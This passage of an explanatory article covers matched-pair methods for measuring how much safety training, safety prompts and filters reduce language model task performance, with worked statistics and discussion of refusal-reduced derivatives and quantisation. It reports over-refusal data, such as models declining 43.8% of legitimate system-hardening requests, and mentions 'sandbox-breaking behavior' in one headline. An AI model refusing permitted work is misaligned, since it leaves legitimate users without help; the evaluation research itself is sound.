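# Matched-pair evaluation of how safety interventions affect language model task performance

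## What a matched-pair comparison measures

A matched-pair evaluation compares two versions of a language model that differ, as far as possible, only in a safety intervention. The intervention may be a round of safety training, a safety prompt placed before every request, or a filter around the model that blocks some requests and answers. Both versions attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluator attributes any difference in their scores to the intervention. The aim is to find out whether making a model safer makes it worse at its work, and if so by how much.

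Such a loss is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that such a tax would give people an incentive to use models that are more capable but less aligned. LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* also counts extra developer time and extra computing. Benchmark scores measure neither, so in a matched-pair evaluation the term covers only lost task performance.

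### Why ordinary scores do not answer the question

Public rankings compare finished products. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If the models near the top of such an index were worse at programming than those further down, the gap could be due to differences in size, training text or much else that varies between developers. The ranking helps a buyer choose a model, but it cannot show what that model would have scored without its safety training.

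The wrong baseline can hide a large loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on a safety dataset, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. They also list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size, at 40.2%. Anyone who used Qwen as the baseline would miss the 17.1-percentage-point drop and conclude that safety training had not reduced accuracy.

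Scores copied from two separate reports may differ for reasons other than the intervention. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how an analyst can test whether such scores differ by more than chance, provided that each comes with a measure of its uncertainty. But even if they do, the reports may have worded the questions differently, or given worked examples to only one model. Such details can affect scores more than the intervention does. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a prompt meant to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and found that the formatting of one benchmark, Lambada, changed scores much more than the prompt did.

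A model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines to attempt, is also not enough to determine the safety tax. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports outright refusals in 12.2% of 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack) and zero for reading logs. Turning away these legitimate users is a real harm, but calculating the safety tax also requires knowing how often the same model, without its safety training, would have given a working answer to the requests it refused. If it would have failed at most of them, the refusals reduced task performance only slightly.

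### The vocabulary of an evaluation

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it acquires in training. They determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a given text. In safety training, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on examples or human ratings that favour harmless answers and the refusal of dangerous requests. Adding a safety prompt or an outside filter does not change the weights.

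A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A task is a problem, such as a mathematics question or a program to repair. An arm of the experiment is one version of the model tested under one fixed set of conditions. A run is one attempt by one arm at one task.

Two runs of the same arm on the same task can end differently because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens; at zero, the software always takes the most likely one. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and reusing it can reproduce a run if the set-up is unchanged. Chance can still affect the two arms differently when they share a seed. Once their probabilities differ, the same random number can select different tokens, and the answers diverge from there.

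Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest, because doing so can change the expected score even though the model is the same. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to one across a set of true-or-false questions, its expected score at a temperature of one is two thirds. At zero, the model always answers correctly when the correct answer was the more likely one and always incorrectly otherwise, so its expected score rises to three quarters.

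The mean score is the average over tasks. Its standard error measures how much that average would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new tasks of the same kind. In Miller's example, a fictional model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a standard error of 0.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, here from about 64.1% to 66.9%. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true mean about 95% of the time.

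A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. A small p-value is therefore evidence against chance as the explanation. The p-value is not the probability that the intervention has no effect. It also doesn't show whether the effect is big enough to matter, because with enough tasks even a trivial loss will produce a tiny p-value.

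### How pairing isolates the intervention

The evaluator wants to know how the model would have done on a task without the intervention. In most fields, nobody can observe this counterfactual for a single case. A patient in a drug trial takes either the drug or the placebo, so the doctor never sees the other outcome. But an evaluator who has a language model both with and without the intervention can give both versions the same problem, and neither attempt affects the other.

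For task *i*, write aᵢ for the score without the intervention and bᵢ for the score with it. The paired difference is

dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ

A positive value means that the intervention costs performance, and a negative value means that performance improved with it. To see what the subtraction does, split each score into parts:

aᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ

bᵢ = tᵢ − cᵢ + fᵢ

Here tᵢ is the score to expect without the intervention, which reflects the difficulty of the task and everything the two arms have in common. The cost of the intervention on that task is cᵢ, while eᵢ and fᵢ are the luck of the particular runs. Subtracting gives

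dᵢ = cᵢ + (eᵢ − fᵢ)

Taking the difference within each pair cancels the shared part tᵢ. Random variation averages out over many tasks and runs, so the mean difference estimates the average performance loss from the intervention.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Each arm attempts five tasks, ten times each, and each entry is the fraction of those ten runs that succeeded.

| Task | Without intervention | With intervention | Paired difference |
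|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.48 | +0.06 |

The scores in each arm run all the way from easy tasks to nearly hopeless ones, while the differences stay within a narrow band. An analyst who treated the two columns as unrelated samples would attach a standard error of about 0.24 to the difference of 0.06. Working from the five paired differences brings it down to about 0.05. (Even that is too large to rule out an effect of zero, which is no surprise with five tasks.)

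Pairing improves precision more when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated across tasks. In Miller's example, both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between them is 0.5, and there is no run-to-run noise. Pairing then removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, since it makes the estimated difference more precise whether or not the models are related. Attributing that difference to a safety intervention, however, requires the models themselves to be matched.

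A shared condition also doesn't always affect both arms equally, so a safety tax is specific to the tasks and conditions tested. Suppose both arms have the same limit on answer length, and safety training has made one of them more long-winded. The limit will cut off more of that arm's answers. The resulting loss in performance is a real effect of the intervention under that limit, but it could shrink or vanish under a higher one.

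### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Researchers have compared models with their own unaligned versions for about as long as they have worried about the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues described the tax as a general concern in 2021 and noted that it is easy to check for a prompt, since one can run the same model with and without it. Their prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python programming benchmarks, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, the prompt caused a small drop in performance that hardly varied with model size. The comparison was close to a matched pair because the parameters were held fixed, but not quite one, because the researchers also recast each problem in the prompted arm as an exchange between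 a human and an assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on human demonstrations and then on human rankings of its answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the score fell from 69.75 to 51.95 when the prompt included worked examples, a difference of +17.80 points (GPT-3 minus the trained model). On RTE, where the model judges whether a passage supports a conclusion, accuracy without worked examples rose from 56.3% to 70.4%, a difference of −14.1 points. The team then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the later training. The resulting model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with worked examples, scoring 69.93, but still trailed it by 4.45 points without them.

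A few weeks later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported "severe" taxes in small models. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models performed better after training than before it when they got no worked examples, and equally well when they did. The researchers called the improvements "alignment bonuses" and warned against extrapolating from small models to large ones.

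These results only loosely match the idea of a safety tax. Bai and colleagues point out that Ouyang's team did no harmlessness training, so the losses on SQuADv2 came from teaching a model to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues' own main comparison is between a raw text predictor and a model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Better instruction-following could raise the scores by more than the harmlessness training lowers them, so the comparison would still show a net gain.

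### What else can produce a difference

A gap between two arms can come from the intervention, other changes to the weights, the serving stack, the scoring, or chance.

Comparing a raw model with a finished assistant doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the developer has also changed the assistant's weights in many other ways. A similar problem affects the less restricted model when it is a copy that a third party altered to refuse less. If the alteration also damaged the copy's abilities, its score will be too low and the safety tax will look smaller than it is.

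The serving stack is the software, hardware and settings used to run a model's weights and produce answers. Two arms with matched weights will still diverge if one runs at lower numerical precision to save memory, or if the software wraps the user's message in a different format before the model reads it. An evaluator who downloads one version and reaches the other through a company's online service may be unable to tell how their serving stacks differ.

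Scoring can favour one arm even when the same rule applies to both. On their automatic benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues cut off every generated answer at the first line break. This does not hurt a model that answers immediately, but a model that had learned to open with a courteous sentence on its own line would lose the point even if the answer that followed was correct. Refusals raise a similar issue, since a rule that marks them as ordinary failures does not distinguish refusal from inability.

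Chance affects the result through the random draws within each run and the selection of tasks. It is the only rival explanation that more data can weaken. Running ten times as many tasks narrows the confidence interval, but the interval will still be centered on the wrong value if the prompt formats are mismatched or the scoring rule is biased.

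## Choosing the two versions of the model

Evaluators can get two versions of a model to compare in four ways. They can save a model before and after its safety training, or train two models that differ only in the safety examples they are trained on. They can run the same weights with and without a safety prompt or filter. Or they can compare an official model with a copy that a third party has altered to refuse less.

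| Pair | What else can change | What a gap in scores can support |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after safety training | Length and style of answers; side effects of any further training | This round of training caused the gap |
| Siblings | Amount and topics of training data; luck of a single training run | The safety examples caused the gap, if the rest of the training was equal |
| Same weights, safeguard on or off | The substitute model that answers blocked requests; length of the input | This version of the prompt or filter caused the gap |
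| Official model and derivative | Damage from the alteration; undocumented changes | The two published models differ, for reasons that may be unclear |

### Before and after safety training

Comparing a model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights) from just before and just after safety training gives the most direct measurement of what that stage did. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made such pairs in *Safety Tax* from three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three have about 32 billion parameters and began as the same general-purpose Qwen model.

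The team trained each model further on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. It used two datasets in separate experiments. DirectRefusal, which the team built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain, an existing dataset, has examples with long chains of thought. To measure safety, the team put 1,000 harmful questions to each version and had an automatic moderation model judge the answers. The harmful score is the percentage judged harmful.

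On three reasoning benchmarks, s1.1-32B averaged 63.40% before safety training. It fell to 32.49% after DirectRefusal and 56.31% after SafeChain, which makes the paired differences +30.91 and +7.09 points. For all three models, the team reports accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, alongside the harmful score (all figures are percentages):

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
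|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

Each trained version started from exactly the weights of its untrained partner, so the extra training must have caused any part of these gaps that is not due to chance. It is harder to tell which aspect of the training was responsible. DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to think briefly, and brief thinking alone may make it worse at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, s1.1-32B's score dropped from 91.60% to 48.80% after DirectRefusal but only to 87.40% after SafeChain. Any further training on a narrow dataset might also lower scores, and a control round of training on harmless examples could show whether it does.

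Some of the smaller gaps could easily be chance, and the tables don't include confidence intervals. The AIME24 mathematics competition has 30 problems, so s1.1-32B's 10-point loss on it after SafeChain is three problems. The GPQA percentages fit its 198-question "Diamond" subset. If the team used that subset, DeepSeek's loss after SafeChain was two questions.

LIMO-32B lost about 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its harmful score rose by a point. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have called the loss a safety tax, although the training produced no measurable gain in safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, records each defence's robustness together with its reported loss of usefulness. A matched-pair evaluation likewise needs to measure both safety and task performance.

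The two checkpoints should also be adjacent, with only the safety intervention between them. If Huang's team had compared the original Qwen model with s1.1-32B after SafeChain, they would have measured a 15.55-point rise in average accuracy, because the reasoning training also came between those two checkpoints.

### Attempts to reduce the loss

DeepSeek's model lost the least from SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues suspected this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the dataset. Text that resembles a model's own output may disturb its weights less. Xie and colleagues built on this idea with a method called distribution-grounded refinement. Before safety training, the model to be trained rewrites each example's chain of thought and answer in its own words. A filter restores the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following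 them. Training then uses the same settings as before.

The model was s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks before any safety training. Its average fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal dataset and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. With another safety dataset, R1-ACT, the average was 21.1% for the original and 42.3% for the rewrite. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, the dataset behind the fall to 40.7% described earlier, raising the average to 44.1%. The average safety score rose from 38.3% before training to at least 96% in every case.

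With DirectRefusal, rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss (30.2 of 39.3 points) and lowered average safety by 3.2 points. Most of the loss that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to safety came from how the examples were written. The remaining losses are still large, at between 9 and 16 points across the three datasets. Xie and colleagues also report that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests a developer could build a pair with far less extra training than Huang's team used.

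Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax formally. Let θ₀ be the weights before safety training and θ the weights after it, and let J be the expected score on harmless reasoning tasks. The safety tax is

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The mean paired difference estimates J(θ₀) − J(θ). Taking the maximum of this quantity and zero means that an improvement counts as a tax of zero. This is reasonable as a definition, but it makes a poor estimator. If safety training had no effect, the measured difference would still be above zero about half the time by chance, and replacing the negative results with zero would make the average tax positive. An evaluator should therefore report the signed difference.

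Their training method tries to avoid the loss at each step. In training, a gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters a score fastest. Call the gradient for safety gₛ and the one for reasoning gᵣ. If the two agree or are at right angles, the safety update goes ahead unchanged. If they conflict, so that their inner product gₛ · gᵣ is negative, the method replaces gₛ with

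gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

This method subtracts the part of the safety update that would have lowered the reasoning score. For very small steps, the safety update then doesn't harm reasoning. Steps of ordinary size can still harm it, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of reasoning task the team used in training.

Sun and colleagues claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and their average scores mostly support this. Over five benchmarks, the average went from 45.94% to 47.39% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.50% to 64.82% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 73.35% to 73.84% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.03% to 92.80%. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell by 6 points, from 39.76% to 33.73%, a much larger drop than in its five-benchmark average.

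The method also mixes mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems into the safety training. The before-and-after difference therefore combines any harm from the safety examples with any benefit from the extra practice. When the team left the reasoning problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.13% on LiveCodeBench, bringing the loss to 9.6 points. Comparing the full method with a model trained only on the reasoning problems would show how much the safety examples alone reduce performance.

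### Sibling models

Sibling models start from the same weights and go through the same training, except that only one is trained on the safety examples. Researchers usually have to train both themselves. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains that the assistants companies release are unsuitable because the companies do not disclose the safety data or the rest of the training. The study therefore focuses on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and trains them under controlled conditions.

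An early example shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 on conversations from their own chat application and from a public dataset called Guanaco. For the sibling, they first removed what they called aligned answers, mostly replies that withheld the information the user had asked for. They kept the training settings the same. The scores, in per cent, were:

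| Benchmark | Untrained LLaMA 2 | With aligned answers | Without aligned answers | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 | +3.68 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 | +1.41 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 | +3.05 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 | +5.49 |

Bekbayev and colleagues concluded that alignment acts like poison in the training data and worsens performance by 4–33% in relative terms. The 33% comes from HumanEval, where the model trained with aligned answers scored 9.15% and the one trained without them scored 12.20%, a difference of five correct programs out of 164. On HumanEval and DROP, the model trained without aligned answers also did worse than LLaMA 2 before any of this training, so part of the loss was not caused by alignment.

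The two models also trained on different amounts of data and a different mix of topics, because removing the aligned answers and the questions that prompted them cut about a third of the data. A better-controlled design would keep the questions and replace each refusal with a helpful answer of similar length, or replace the removed conversations with neutral ones.

Bekbayev and colleagues report a single score for each sibling, with no repeated training runs and no confidence intervals. Training is partly random, so two models trained on identical data in a different order will score slightly differently. With one model per dataset, evaluators cannot separate this variation from the effect of the data, however many benchmark questions the models answer. The omission is common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical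 tests to compare results.

Large developers keep comparable variants of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", which the company used to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Such variants would be well suited to measuring the safety tax in a leading model if the rest of their training was the same, which only the developer can check.

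### One set of weights under different safeguards

When both versions of the model use the same weights, training can't explain a difference in their performance. Anyone who can edit the text placed before a request can create such a pair by adding a safety prompt to one version, as Askell's team did in 2021. But the prompt also lengthens the input, and a long prompt on any subject might affect the answers. A difference can therefore be attributed only to that prompt as worded, and testing a neutral prompt of equal length would help show whether the safety content was responsible.

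A much larger recent example uses filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one model that share the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. On most interfaces, when a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

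Anthropic's summary table has scores for both configurations on four benchmarks. Mythos 5 led by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which both test software repair. The two tied on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the ability to operate a computer. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials on that benchmark, the filter handed the rest of the work to Opus 4.8.

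If the filter has no effect on the trials it leaves alone, the whole 3.7-point gap comes from the 20.9% of trials where it intervened, an average loss of about 18 points on those trials. That is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 by itself scored 82.7% on the full benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. The filter may have selected tasks on which Opus is especially weak, or Opus may have done badly because it had to take over partway through a task. With 89 tasks, chance may also have contributed.

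The intervention includes what happens after the filter blocks a question, which can matter more than the filter's accuracy. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, gives two results from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when Vals counted each refusal as a failure. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because the evaluators differ, but it suggests that the filter lowers the score on science questions by about one point for a customer who gets the substitute answer and by nearly forty for one who gets no answer.

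The four benchmarks leave out the tasks that the filter affects most. Anthropic did not report a Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that kind of work. It also left Fable 5 out of its cybersecurity results. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The filter is meant to block such attempts, so a lower score on ExploitBench doesn't count as a tax, but blocking ProgramBench tasks can be a tax because the filter isn't meant to stop all of them.

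Outside evaluators could not repeat the comparison because Mythos 5, one of its two arms, was not public. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark, instead split Fable 5's results by whether the filter had diverted the task to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so they are not a matched pair, and the diverted tasks may have been harder.

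The less restricted version may have filters too. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, so an evaluator would need to find out which configuration produced a given score. Filters also change from one release to the next. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. The drop was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. A performance loss measured on the earlier release may greatly overstate the loss on the later one.

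### An official model and a refusal-reduced derivative

Many developers publish only the finished version of a model. Evaluators who want a less restricted version for comparison may then use a derivative modified to refuse less, which is free to download and runs on the same hardware. This derivative is not equivalent to the model before safety training. Safety training can change how a model reasons and how long its answers are, as well as what it refuses. Suppressing the refusals later does not necessarily undo the other changes, and may cause new damage.

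To see what this does to the estimate, write s for the official model's mean score and v for the derivative's. Let u be the score that the model would have had without any safety training. The safety tax is u − s, but the evaluator can observe only

v − s = (u − s) − (u − v)

The measured difference is too small by u − v, the amount by which the derivative scores below a model that never had safety training. Suppose the official model scores 60% and would have scored 64% without its safety training, while the derivative scores 54%. The true tax is +4 points, but the comparison gives −6, which wrongly suggests that safety training improved the model.

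Losses of that size do occur. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on harmless problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, before and after an alteration that suppressed refusals. The altered models did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) also found that altered derivatives made different decisions from the official models, even on a task that the official models never refused.

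In these studies, the researchers at least knew what had been done to each model. A derivative from a public website may come from an anonymous author who doesn't say which method they used, whether they trained the model further, or which release they started from. The evaluator then can't attribute a gap in scores between the two versions to safety training.

Such a pair can still show how refusals affect performance. If the derivative completes tasks that the official model declines, and its total score is higher despite any damage from the alteration, refusals probably lower the official model's score by at least the measured gap. This assumes that the alteration did not improve the model in some other way. The comparison also does not measure the loss of skills that safety training may have eroded, since the derivative may lack them too.

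### Checking that the labels are true

The names of the two versions in any pair are not evidence that they behave differently. *Refuse without Refusal* found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official assistant model, complied with about 70% of the requests on a benchmark of harmful prompts, so a derivative altered to refuse less would have few refusals left to remove. Alterations also differ in how much they reduce refusals. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compares two of them across six models. One cut refusal rates by 74.4% in ordinary assistants but only 29.3% in reasoning models, while the other cut them by 62.3% and 45.3%, respectively.

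A label check catches such cases with little effort. Before the main evaluation, the evaluator gives both arms a few fixed prompts under the same conditions the evaluation will use. Some should be clearly harmful requests that the more restricted arm ought to decline, and others harmless requests that both arms ought to answer. The evaluator then reads the replies and counts the refusals. If a filter may send requests to another model, the evaluator should also check the logs, because the text of an answer may not reveal the switch. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry.

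Ten harmful prompts are enough to show a difference if one arm refuses nine and the other refuses none, but too few for a model like Mistral's, which would refuse about three. If two identical arms were given ten prompts each and refused three in total, all three refusals would fall in the same arm about one time in five by chance. The prompts should also resemble the evaluation tasks, since a derivative that talks freely about drugs may still refuse to probe a test server for weaknesses.

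## Matching quantisation, prompt templates and serving

After choosing the pair, the evaluator has to make sure the serving stack treats both arms alike. Mismatches are easy to miss because the answers often still look normal. To find them, the evaluator can follow a request through the stack and compare the two arms at each step.

### From message to answer

Each arm's chat template, a file usually downloaded with the weights, turns the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and the task into the exact text the model reads. It marks where each speaker's turn begins and may add a default system prompt, today's date or a switch that turns reasoning on. A refusal-reduced derivative can come with an older or edited template, which the server will use without warning.

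The tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. If a third party has changed the tokeniser's files, the same text can become a different sequence of numbers. The template and the tokeniser may also each add the marker that opens a text, so it appears twice in one arm and once in the other. If a task is longer than the context limit (the most text the model can take in), some software drops part of it without reporting an error.

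The weights turn this sequence into probabilities for the next token. Developers usually publish weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format, which this section counts as full precision. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Third parties offer quantised weight files at eight, four or fewer bits per weight. A server can also quantise its working memory of the conversation without changing the weight files. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with that working memory and part of the computation at lower precision. Its accuracy over several benchmarks fell by 0.79 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who compared only the weight files would not have found the cause.

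The inference engine, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, is the program that does the arithmetic. Engines often have several implementations of the same operation. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) describes a popular library, transformers, that chose between three implementations of one type of layer according to which other packages were on the machine. The version used in the paper did not report which one it chose. In tests of two models that pick one answer from a fixed list, switching the implementation changed 10 of 2,400 answers for the 9-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Two arms run on different machines could therefore differ because one machine has an unrelated package installed.

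The sampling settings can differ too. Many open models come with recommended values. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3, for which the recommended settings are a temperature of 0.7 and sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens. Some engines load these values from a file in the model's folder. If a derivative's author left the file out, that arm will run at the engine's defaults. The output limit, which stops an answer after a set number of tokens, can differ in the same way.

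Finally, a parser extracts the answer to be scored. It may strip out the reasoning, look for a final number or convert the text into a command for a tool. If it looks for a marker that only one arm's template produces, it will count the other arm's correct answers as missing. A large gap between the arms in the share of answers the parser fails to extract is a reason to read some of those answers before trusting the scores.

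### Why the same bit width is not a match

A quantiser rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Four bits allow 16 values but do not determine where those values lie.

Helcig and colleagues give the example of weights that range from −0.8 to 1.2. An asymmetric grid covers exactly that range, so 16 evenly spaced values lie 2.0/15 ≈ 0.133 apart. A symmetric grid is centred on zero and has to reach 1.2 on both sides. It covers a range of 2.4, so its values lie 0.16 apart, and those below −0.8 are nearly useless. The variance of the rounding error is roughly the square of the spacing divided by 12. The symmetric grid therefore has

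(0.16 / 0.133)² ≈ 1.44

times the error variance of the asymmetric one. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the asymmetric 4-bit version kept 88.4% of the full-precision score and the symmetric version 82.5%. If a model scores 50% at full precision, these percentages work out to 44.2% and 41.3%. An evaluator who used one grid for each arm could thus mistake a 3-point difference between quantisers for a safety tax.

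Quantisers also differ in which parts of the model they leave at higher precision and whether they round intermediate results as well as weights. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared two common 4-bit formats, Q4_K_M (16.6 gigabytes) and NVFP4 (20.0 gigabytes), on their 27-billion-parameter model. Over 31,275 questions, accuracy fell by 0.02 points with Q4_K_M and by 0.65 points with NVFP4.

Equal accuracy does not show that two quantisation formats are interchangeable. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1% and 77.2%, but compared with the full-precision model, 2.72% of answers flipped in one and 4.08% in the other.

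Using one quantiser for both arms removes most of these differences, but perhaps not all. Many quantisers adjust the grid to a sample of typical inputs, called calibration data. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) applied the same 8-bit recipe to image-recognition models with two separate samples of 256 inputs. Where the recipe preserved accuracy, it changed 2.4–4.1% of the original model's decisions, and the two quantised copies disagreed with each other about as often. Language models may behave differently, but using the same calibration text for both arms takes no extra work.

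### Crossing precision with the intervention

Identical quantisation can still reduce performance by different amounts in the two arms. The effect of the safety intervention then depends on the precision, which statisticians call an interaction. Rounding tends to change an answer when the model assigns two options nearly equal probability, and safety training can create such near-ties, for instance between answering and refusing a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one.

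Quantisation can also lengthen answers. Helcig and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B used 2.9% more reasoning tokens on school mathematics problems after ordinary 4-bit quantisation. If safety training had already brought one arm close to the output limit, the extra length would reduce that arm's performance more. Quantisation also appears to affect behaviour that safety training tries to control. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) reports that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantisation, while overall bias scores did not change. These findings make an interaction between quantisation and safety training plausible, but neither study measured its effect on a safety tax.

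The simplest remedy is to run both arms at full precision. If the model is too large for that, or if people will mainly use it in quantised form, the evaluator can run four arms, with and without the intervention at each precision. Here is an invented example:

| | Without intervention | With intervention | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 62% | 58% | +4 points |
| 4-bit | 60% | 51% | +9 points |
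| Loss from quantisation | 2 points | 7 points | |

The interaction is the safety tax at 4 bits minus the safety tax at full precision:

(60 − 51) − (62 − 58) = +5 points

Subtracting the two quantisation losses gives the same answer, 7 − 2 = 5. In this example, 4-bit quantisation more than doubles the tax.

The table also shows that quantising only one arm can make the 4-point tax appear as 11 points or as 2, depending on which arm is quantised. Comparing the full-precision model without the intervention to the 4-bit model with it gives 62 − 51 = 11 points, made up of the 4-point tax and a 7-point loss from quantisation. Swapping the precisions gives 60 − 58 = 2 points.

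For task *i*, let dᵢ(4) be the paired difference at 4 bits and dᵢ(16) the paired difference at full precision. The interaction on that task is dᵢ(4) − dᵢ(16), and the estimate is its average over all tasks. If the taxes at 4 bits and at full precision have equal standard errors and independent errors, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average tax, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many tasks. With few tasks, an interaction estimate near zero is weak evidence that quantisation doesn't change the tax.

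### Fafuła's matched comparison

Fafuła took unusual care to serve official models and their derivatives in the same way, but still had to discard two sets of results. The study paired Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 each with a refusal-reduced derivative made by huihui-ai, a third party. Fafuła ran all four models in BF16 exactly as published, on the same version of vLLM, with the same launch options, a context limit of 16,384 tokens and a temperature of 1.0.

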